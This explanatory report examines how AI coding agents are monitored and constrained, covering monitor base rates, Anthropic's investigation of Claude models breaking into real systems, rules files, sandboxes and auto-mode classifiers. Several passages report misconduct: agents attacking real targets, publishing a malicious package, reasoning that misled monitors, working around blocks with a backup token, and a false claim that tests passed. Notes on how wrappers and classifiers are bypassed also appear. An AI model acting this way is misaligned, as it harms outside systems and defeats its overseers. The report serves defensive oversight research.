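| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 4,090 flags (2.2%) correctly identify a bad session. If each flag takes ten minutes to read, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read them all.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

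*r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Better recall barely changes the result. With perfect recall, 2.4% of the flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.009%.

The invented base rate is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that the company's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, or fewer than 100 in a million, and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in under 0.0002%, or fewer than two in a million. At the second rate, the monitor in the example would raise more than 2,000 false alarms for every real case. These rates are only a rough guide, because a completion is usually only part of a session and the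 monitoring may have missed some cases.

OpenAI's monitor escalated far fewer false alarms than the one in the example, which would have produced at least 40,000 over ten million sessions. Any monitor can be set to raise fewer alerts by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then usually miss more bad sessions. The low number of alerts makes the system practical to run, but it doesn't show how many bad sessions the system misses.

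### Severity levels, second passes and audits

Severity levels help people decide what to read first. Suppose the monitor in the example rates 200 of its 4,090 flags as severe, and 50 of those are correct. A reviewer who starts with the severe flags finds a bad session in about one in four and finishes all 200 in about 33 hours. The other 40 bad sessions are among the 3,890 lower-rated flags, of which only about 1% are correct. Severity levels help only if the ratings are informative, because a monitor that misreads a harmless deletion as sabotage will put that false flag at the top of the list.

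A second pass applies a slower, more careful check to the sessions the first pass flagged. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 81 correct flags and about 200 false ones remain, so 29% of the remaining flags are correct. The second pass also drops nine real cases, which lowers overall recall to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both use the same model and read the same misleading text, the second may repeat the first one's error.

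In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and attacked real systems. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

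Finding all four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of high recall. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company, so a search that finds them might miss other kinds of incidents.

Random audits, in which people read sessions whether or not the monitor flagged them, can find failures the monitor missed, but they need enormous samples when failures are rare. In the example, the monitor passed 995,910 sessions, ten of them bad. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten, and would need to read more than a quarter of them to have a 95% chance.

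If people read 3,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged sessions is bad. But the monitor could still have missed almost 1,000 bad sessions, so its recall could be as low as 8%. Audits are much better at finding common problems that nobody told the monitor to look for. A team can measure recall on rare problems by planting sessions it knows are bad and counting how many the monitor flags, but the result applies only to the kinds of misconduct the team thought to plant.

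### Mistake, recklessness or concealment

After a monitor flags a serious session, someone has to work out what went wrong. Anthropic's September assessment of the four break-ins is the most detailed public attempt. Its investigators looked closely at three incidents. They read the model's actions and reasoning, interrupted copies of the session to ask the model questions, examined the model's activations, and reran the session from chosen points with edited evidence.

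A model that has made an honest mistake should change its behavior when given better evidence, whereas a reckless model will carry on. Concealment should leave other signs, such as statements that conflict with information the model appears to have, or attempts to hide its actions.

| Model | What its reasoning said | What further tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | Copies that saw each tool result alone judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly said so for about 1% |
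| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped | In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but part of the exercise | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |

Opus 4.7's case is closest to an ordinary mistake. The real company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed it was allowed to attack the company. Anthropic still calls this reckless, because the model almost never questioned the assumption.

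The comparison with fresh copies is weaker evidence against Mythos 5 than it appears, because the original had been falsely told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The copies saw the results without that context, so some of the gap may come from the original's reasonable inference from that statement. The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse. Soon after it committed to uploading a malicious software package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

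Anthropic also tested whether the models were continuing a course of action mainly because they had already begun it, by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. The other two models followed the same pattern.

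The research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but the reruns suggest that stopping at that moment was partly luck. Someone who read only the original transcript might reasonably have trusted the model more, which is why an agent shouldn't be judged by one session. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. Part of the problem was that the original instructions gave it no acceptable way to stop.

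Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in any of the incidents. It is less clear whether their reasoning was honest. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. If two of its answers contradict each other, at least one doesn't honestly report what it believed. Its activations sometimes suggested that it was treating the systems as real while it called them simulated in its reasoning, but the tools that interpret activations can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

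Transcripts can establish what a model did and what evidence it had, and reruns let investigators estimate how it responds when the evidence changes. Neither can establish what the model believed. Reruns are also imperfect because the model may continue misconduct that is already in the text it receives. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

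The same biased reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning traces after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. This failure did not require the monitors to collude with the model. A second monitor that receives only the actions and tool results might avoid this error, but it would miss whatever the trace reveals in other cases.

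### Unintended actions in ordinary tasks

In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In October, it reported other actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Besides the workarounds described earlier, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

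According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases Anthropic describes in detail began with tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence". When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. It is unclear from this label whether Claude misunderstood the obstacles or ignored them. Clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits of network access might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic doesn't consider better wording enough, because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

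### Delays in detection

In one of the form submissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, so the police had little reason to raise an alarm. Anthropic's review was also largely retrospective. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes automated monitors that Anthropic runs over past evaluation transcripts. Probably nobody was looking for this kind of action when it happened, and a submitted form is easy to overlook among millions of routine tool calls.

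A longer delay has a better-documented cause. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on July 30. That search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set that also had internet access, so even an accurate monitor could not have flagged those sessions. Staff noticed the omission while collecting transcripts for METR.

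Long sessions add another delay if a monitor runs only after the session ends. The runs in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If an agent did something harmful in the first hour of a 34-hour session, a monitor that took 30 minutes to review the finished session would report it more than 33 hours later. The Mythos 5 package was online for less than an hour before the repository removed it, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added monitors that can intervene during a session. Anthropic's can block an action and alert a person, and OpenAI's can pause the work.

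## Written rules and enforced limits

Logs and reports help a developer find out what an agent has done. Developers can influence what it does next by writing rules for the model to read, or by setting limits outside the model that block an action even if the model attempts it.

### How a rules file reaches the model

A rules file is a text file kept with a project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness adds its contents to the model's input at the start of each session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two harnesses do this. Claude Code puts the file in a message directly after Anthropic's own instructions, with a preamble telling the model that it "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex uses a similar message without the emphatic wording. The project's code reaches the model later, as the output of a tool that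 opens files.

Companies train models to prioritise instructions over text from tools, to defend against prompt injection. The same training makes a model prioritise a line in the rules file over anything it reads in the code.

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a rules file, and the median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Prohibitions made up 15.8% of a project's directives, and 74.0% of directives came without a reason.

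The statements were most often about code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. About half of the projects with a file had a rule about verifying work before calling it done. A language model labeled the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with its choice of subject only 43% to 50% of the time, so the figures for subjects are rough.

### What rules files do to an agent's work

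An agent can follow a rules file without getting better at its job. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether agents followed these files and whether the files improved their work. It tested four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from well-known Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written rules files. Each agent worked without a rules file and with one that a model had generated. On the new tasks, it also worked with the developers' own file.

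The agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, but they didn't clearly solve more tasks. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the benchmark and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be due to chance. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% or more on average, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

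*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from another version of the benchmark, chosen because the agent had solved each one once or twice in three attempts. It solved 50.0% with no rules and 63.8% with a carefully chosen set. But it also solved 63.8% with three rule files picked at random from other projects, and rules for the wrong kind of software did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any instructions at all makes the model work more carefully.

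A simpler explanation may be that the baseline score was low by chance. Every comparison used the same 58 attempts without rules. When Zhang and colleagues reran those tasks without rules for a second experiment, the agent solved 60.3%. Compared with that score, the chosen and random sets gain only 3.5 points, and at least three of the other sets do worse than no rules.

The advice to write prohibitions comes from the same research. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time, running 35 tasks after each removal. Removing any of three rules lowered the success rate by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised it by more than five points, and all four were positive instructions, such as "follow code style". Removing any of the other 11 made little difference.

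This pattern is based on only seven rules, and it disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. Only one rule had a statistically significant effect by itself, and that effect wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The benchmark may also favour prohibitions of this kind, because a patch that leaves unrelated code alone is less likely to break a test, while the tests don't measure style.

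McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured only whether the agent obeyed a written rule. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of the rules files included an instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent did so in roughly 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons, and never wrote the comment when the rule was absent. Compliance did not change detectably when McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, changed the rule's position, split the instructions across several files or added a contradictory rule in a second file.

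Compliance varied widely with the task. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when building a dashboard and 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. In the dashboard's component files, it dropped from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, and one of the three longer tasks had no steady decline, so somebody should repeat the test before relying on this result.

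### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Gloaguen et al. and Zhang et al. counted solved tasks, while McMillan counted obeyed instructions. An agent could follow a rule about commit messages every time and solve no more tasks, because the benchmark's tests don't check commit messages. *Harness-IF* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures compliance separately, using evidence from the run to mark each rule as passed, failed or not applicable.

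The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining gap. A gain of 13.8 points on 58 tasks means eight more tasks solved. If rules made no difference to the other 442 tasks in the full benchmark, the overall gain would be 1.6 points. That is close to the 2.4% that Gloaguen and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Rules also differ in how often the agent has to follow them. Choosing the right package manager may take one decision, but a rule about every function applies 15 or more times in a long session. An agent that complied 95% of the time, independently for each function, would follow the rule every time in only 44% of sessions with 16 functions.

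### Stale rules

Many statements in rules files describe the code, and they become false when the code changes. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. But 81.8% of the popular projects in Zarzycki's census had edited their instructions at least once.

Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated rules file by building 40 small Python projects in which the file and the existing code used different conventions. For example, the rule might be to report messages with `print`, while every module used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

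Claude Code reported the mismatch in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex reported it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working modules to fit the file, and 17 of those runs broke tests that had passed before.

Xu and Wu then repeated the experiment with one sentence added to the user's personal rules file, which applies to every project. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting old modules, all the tests passed, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

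The fix works when the file is out of date, which is the only case Xu and Wu tested. Teams also write rules to abandon an old habit, and then the code is what needs to change. An agent given the extra sentence would probably keep copying the old habit. If that habit is a security flaw, such as building database queries from raw user input, the result could be worse than inconsistent style. Asking the agent to list conflicts doesn't carry this risk, so a cautious team could adopt only that half of the sentence and decide each conflict itself.

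### From permission rules to sandboxes

An enforced limit doesn't depend on how the model interprets a written rule. A team that wants to stop an agent from deleting anything in a folder called `backups` could use any of four layers of enforcement, which differ in what they can detect.

The harness compares each request from the agent with the patterns in its permission rules, then allows the request, refuses it or asks the user. Claude Code's patterns can cover tools, commands, file paths and web domains. For example, a rule could refuse any `rm` command that names the `backups` folder. But the agent could still delete the files with a short Python script, because the harness would receive only a request to run Python.

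A hook can apply any test that a programmer can write. Before the Python command ran, a hook could read the script and block the command if the script mentioned the folder. This check would miss a script that assembled the folder's name while running. Some hooks use a language model to decide, which brings back the uncertainty of a model's judgment.

An operating-system policy, such as one enforced by SELinux or AppArmor on Linux, applies to every program the agent starts. The system would refuse the deletion whether it came from `rm` or from a script, as long as the agent lacked permission to change the policy. However, an ordinary file policy can't depend on whether the user asked for the deletion. ActPlane, a research system for enforcing rules at this level, detected 77.2% of violations in its evaluation, compared with 34% to 40% for three baselines.

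A sandbox restricts what the agent can reach. If it leaves out the `backups` folder or makes it read-only, the agent can't delete the files in that folder. The agent can still damage anything inside the sandbox that it has permission to change. A sandbox on the developer's machine also won't protect copies on a remote server if the agent can reach that server and has the password.

Settings that control a coding agent's access are easy to misread. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, notes that a list of allowed web domains in Claude Code's sandbox blocks nothing unless a stricter setting is also on. Yan's own reference table described another setting as restricting the agent to certain folders, but it gives the agent access to extra ones.

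### How many written rules have a matching control

Yan examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find out how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. A program searched for words such as "never" and "must", and a language model identified 870 security rules among the results. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. By their strictest standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Looser standards gave figures of up to about 16%.

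Most rules fail the strict standard because the command or file path alone isn't enough to determine whether an action breaks the rule. A permission rule can block `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, but it can't determine whether the team is "cutting a release" or check a commit for passwords. Rules with "never" had a matching control about as often as rules with "always".

Yan did not count hooks as built-in controls, because someone has to write a program or connect another tool to make the decision. Many of the remaining rules may therefore be enforceable with some extra work, and some teams may already enforce them elsewhere. The search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. The low percentage still matters because a developer who writes "never" isn't told whether anything will enforce it.

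### One prohibition in prose and in code

The rules file for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, contains the line "NEVER use `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files". Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, uses it to demonstrate a system that turns such lines into programs. ContextCov places a small wrapper in front of the real `npm`, and the wrapper passes each command to a check before running it. A simplified check might be:

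```python
def check(cmd, args, env):
    forbidden = (["run", "compile"], ["run-script", "compile"])
    if cmd == "npm" and args[:2] in forbidden:
        return "block"
    return "allow"
```

A team can test this as it would any other code:

| Command | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run compile` | Block | Block |
| `npm run-script compile` (the same command under its longer name) | Block | Block |
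| `npm test` | Allow | Allow |
| `npm run compile-docs` (a different script) | Allow | Allow |
| `npm --silent run compile` | Block | Allow |
| `/usr/local/bin/npm run compile` | Block | The check never runs |

The fifth case fails because the wrapper checks only the first two words after `npm`, which a programmer could fix in a few minutes. The last case is harder to fix because the agent calls the real program by its full path, so the wrapper never receives the command and a lower layer would have to catch it. The prose version covers both cases, since any reader would understand that they break the rule, but nothing stops the agent from ignoring it.

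Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 in the open-source agent OpenCode. A model wrote a rules file for each project from the project's existing documentation and settings, and ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks. With the rules file alone, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. When the agent also received ContextCov's error messages, with up to five rounds of correction, 88.3% did. It solved slightly more tasks as well (57.3%, up from 53.0%).

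This comparison favours ContextCov, because the same checks that gave the agent feedback also decided whether its patch complied. The checks are also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code and confirmed 82.81% of them. So a patch may sometimes have been counted as compliant because it satisfied a mistaken check. ContextCov also deliberately interprets vague rules strictly. For example, if a rule says "Use pnpm", it blocks three rival package managers everywhere, even if the rule's author meant only one folder.

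In a second comparison, which used a language model as a critic, only 50.3% of patches complied. That figure may not be comparable with the other two. The paper reports 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 problems for both the executable checks and the critic's own verdicts, so one set of numbers may be a copy of the other.

### A rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026) describes an attempt to compare a rules file directly with an enforced limit. Sandeep Dhuri asked Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) to extend small web applications in three steps. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the others on about 12 each. Dhuri wrote hidden tests from the task descriptions and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run.

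The experiment had three arms: no file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. The neutral file helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having more to read. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts so the prompts wouldn't interfere. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed after the last step.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
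|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's score fell sharply because two of the rules conflicted. One required an "idempotency key" for any operation that a caller might retry. The key is a label sent with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid, say, charging a customer twice. The other rule told the agent to implement only what each task asked for. Codex added the key to operations where the task hadn't mentioned it, and its code rejected requests without one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

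In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the task complete even though fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. In one case it wrote that all 17 tests had passed, when only one of the three hidden tests had. All 11 steps came from four applications, and the mistake in each application's first step carried over to the later ones, so this is closer to four errors than 11. Codex's own tests passed, and its first message for each application mentioned the new requirement. A developer could have caught the problem by comparing that message with the task.

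Dhuri had not planned the clash and accepts that Codex's interpretation is defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Better wording might have prevented the whole loss. The result is still evidence against using a rules file as a control, because the same text had little effect on three agents and lowered the fourth's score by almost a third. The experiment does not measure how often this happens, because each agent attempted each task only once per arm, apart from a few repeats.

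The experiment also couldn't show that the rules prevent bugs. Automated checkers raised 31 warnings about the agents' code, but all were false alarms. No arm had real bugs of the kinds the checkers looked for, so the rules file couldn't reduce them.

Dhuri also gave three of the agents four opportunities to cross a line:

- The service refused a request, and the documentation described a forbidden route that would have worked.
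- The agent's access token was no use for the task, but a more powerful token and a destructive command were within reach.
- Text that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send its token elsewhere.
- A file recommended installing an invented software package.

For the first three, Dhuri built a gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to the simulated service and logged them. Dhuri planned to test agents with no file and agents with the rules file, running each group once with the gate and once without it. But an error in the launch script put all of these runs behind the gate, and only the neutral-file runs went without it. Dhuri discovered this on 12 November, more than two weeks after the runs had finished. The main question, whether a rules file alone keeps agents from breaking the rules, is therefore still open.

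The gate's log shows that agents tried to cross the limit in three of 45 runs with no file and two of 45 with the rules file. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. With the neutral file and no gate, similar requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules helped.

Written rules can evidently change what an agent does at a boundary. In a side result from the runs with the spare token, OpenCode used the token successfully in all five runs with no file and four of five with the neutral file, but in none of the five with a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given. It tried once under that rule, and the gate stopped it. Yan cites other research in which deleting one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero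 to 17.1%. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra likewise attacked outside targets far less often when the rules explicitly excluded the internet. But it still attacked some, and a single attack could do lasting harm.

### What to write and what to enforce

The choice between a written rule and an enforced limit depends mainly on what would happen if the agent broke the rule once. If an agent follows a written rule 98% of the time, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 50 independent situations is about 64%. That risk is tolerable for a naming convention but not for a ban on deleting customer records.

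| Requirement | Example | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference or matter of judgment | Keep functions short | Rules file |
| A fact the agent can't easily find in the project | Which test server to use | Rules file |
| A ban on a particular command or file | Never run `npm publish` | Permission rule that refuses it |
| An action that needs consent | Push changes only when asked | Permission prompt |
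| A ban that depends on what a file contains | Never commit passwords | Hook, or an automatic check before merging |
| A ban where one mistake could do lasting harm | Never change the live database | Sandbox, with no database password inside it |
| A requirement that no program can fully check | Never log customers' private details | Rules file, an imperfect scanner and human review |

The rules file should be short, since every line adds to what the agent must process and general overviews don't seem to help. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the project's other documentation leaves out. The file should specify which rule takes priority when two could conflict. In Dhuri's experiment, a sentence limiting idempotency keys to the operations named in the task might have kept Codex from losing points.

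An enforced limit often needs a written explanation as well. After the gate first blocked its request to a destructive route, OpenCode tried six more times, using other request types and a token from a backup file. ContextCov's error messages quote the rule and suggest a permitted alternative, so the agent has something to do other than look for a workaround. The team should also keep the settings for its limits where the agent can't edit them, because otherwise the agent could remove the rule that blocked it.

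## Approving actions: people and automated classifiers

A permission prompt protects a project only if somebody reads it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness stops before most edits and commands, shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. A user may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that answers most of them for the user.

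### Why approval becomes habitual

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands, and boredom can't explain why OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. People also often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, while there is usually nothing to improve about a command that runs the tests.

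Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more informative. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. These rules often covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command that began with `python`. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) quotes a developer who had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

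### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions before they run. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as an option. It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Each action that the agent proposes goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. A rule that refuses a command settles the matter, and so does a narrow rule that allows one. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let almost any command skip the later checks.
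2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. A few protected files, including the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. Its first stage produces a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs.
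4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage takes the same input, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent gets the refusal as a tool result. Its instructions are to find a safer way forward and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

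A separate program scans tool results before they reach the agent. If a web page or file seems to contain a prompt injection, the program adds a warning.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No rule covered the command and it wasn't an edit to the project, so it went to the classifier, which blocked it. The agent then asked the user what to do.

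The sixth step is weaker when no user is present. In March, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's later documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long run, but it also gives a persistent agent more chances to find a harmful command that the classifier allows.

### What the classifier's instructions contain

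The classifier works from a long written policy. One part, the same for every user, covers how to interpret actions and consent. The classifier has to judge a command by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix.

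Teams can edit the other three parts, which list the systems the classifier should trust, the actions it should block and the exceptions it should allow. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already connected to it. The list of blocked actions had more than 20 entries in March and has grown a good deal since, and now includes, for example, disabling a test that guards a security feature.

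A user can also set limits in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. But the classifier has to find that instruction in the conversation each time, and it may be lost when the harness compresses a long session. So Anthropic recommends a permission rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

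### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's rules file and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's prose and all tool results.

Removing the agent's prose from the classifier's input prevents the agent from using arguments to get an action approved. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion. The monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in had a similar weakness.

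Removing tool results from the classifier's input keeps out prompt injections. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to. Even without the file, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the prose and tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

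But the classifier often lacks the facts it needs. If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whose job it is, or even whether the agent invented the number. Anthropic has the harness gather some of these missing facts itself. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

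### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March, when it ran on an older model.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

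The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, because agents really attempted those actions. But it represents only about nine misses. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed proportion, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this gives (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or about 9% to 30%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from one miss in 11 to nearly one in three.

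The interval accounts only for random variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The sample therefore excludes any such actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite work on the shared server. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

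### People against the classifier

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and auto mode. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

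| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could block a command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

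Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the best evidence for approval fatigue, though the testers who answered that many prompts may have been less careful from the start.

The 13.6% may not be the rate for developers in general. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did best in it. The testers worked in a project set up for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, and developers are probably more careful with code they depend on. The commands were also "clearly dangerous" and unrelated to the task, which makes them easier for a classifier with a list of forbidden actions to catch than real overeager actions, which tend to look like part of the task.

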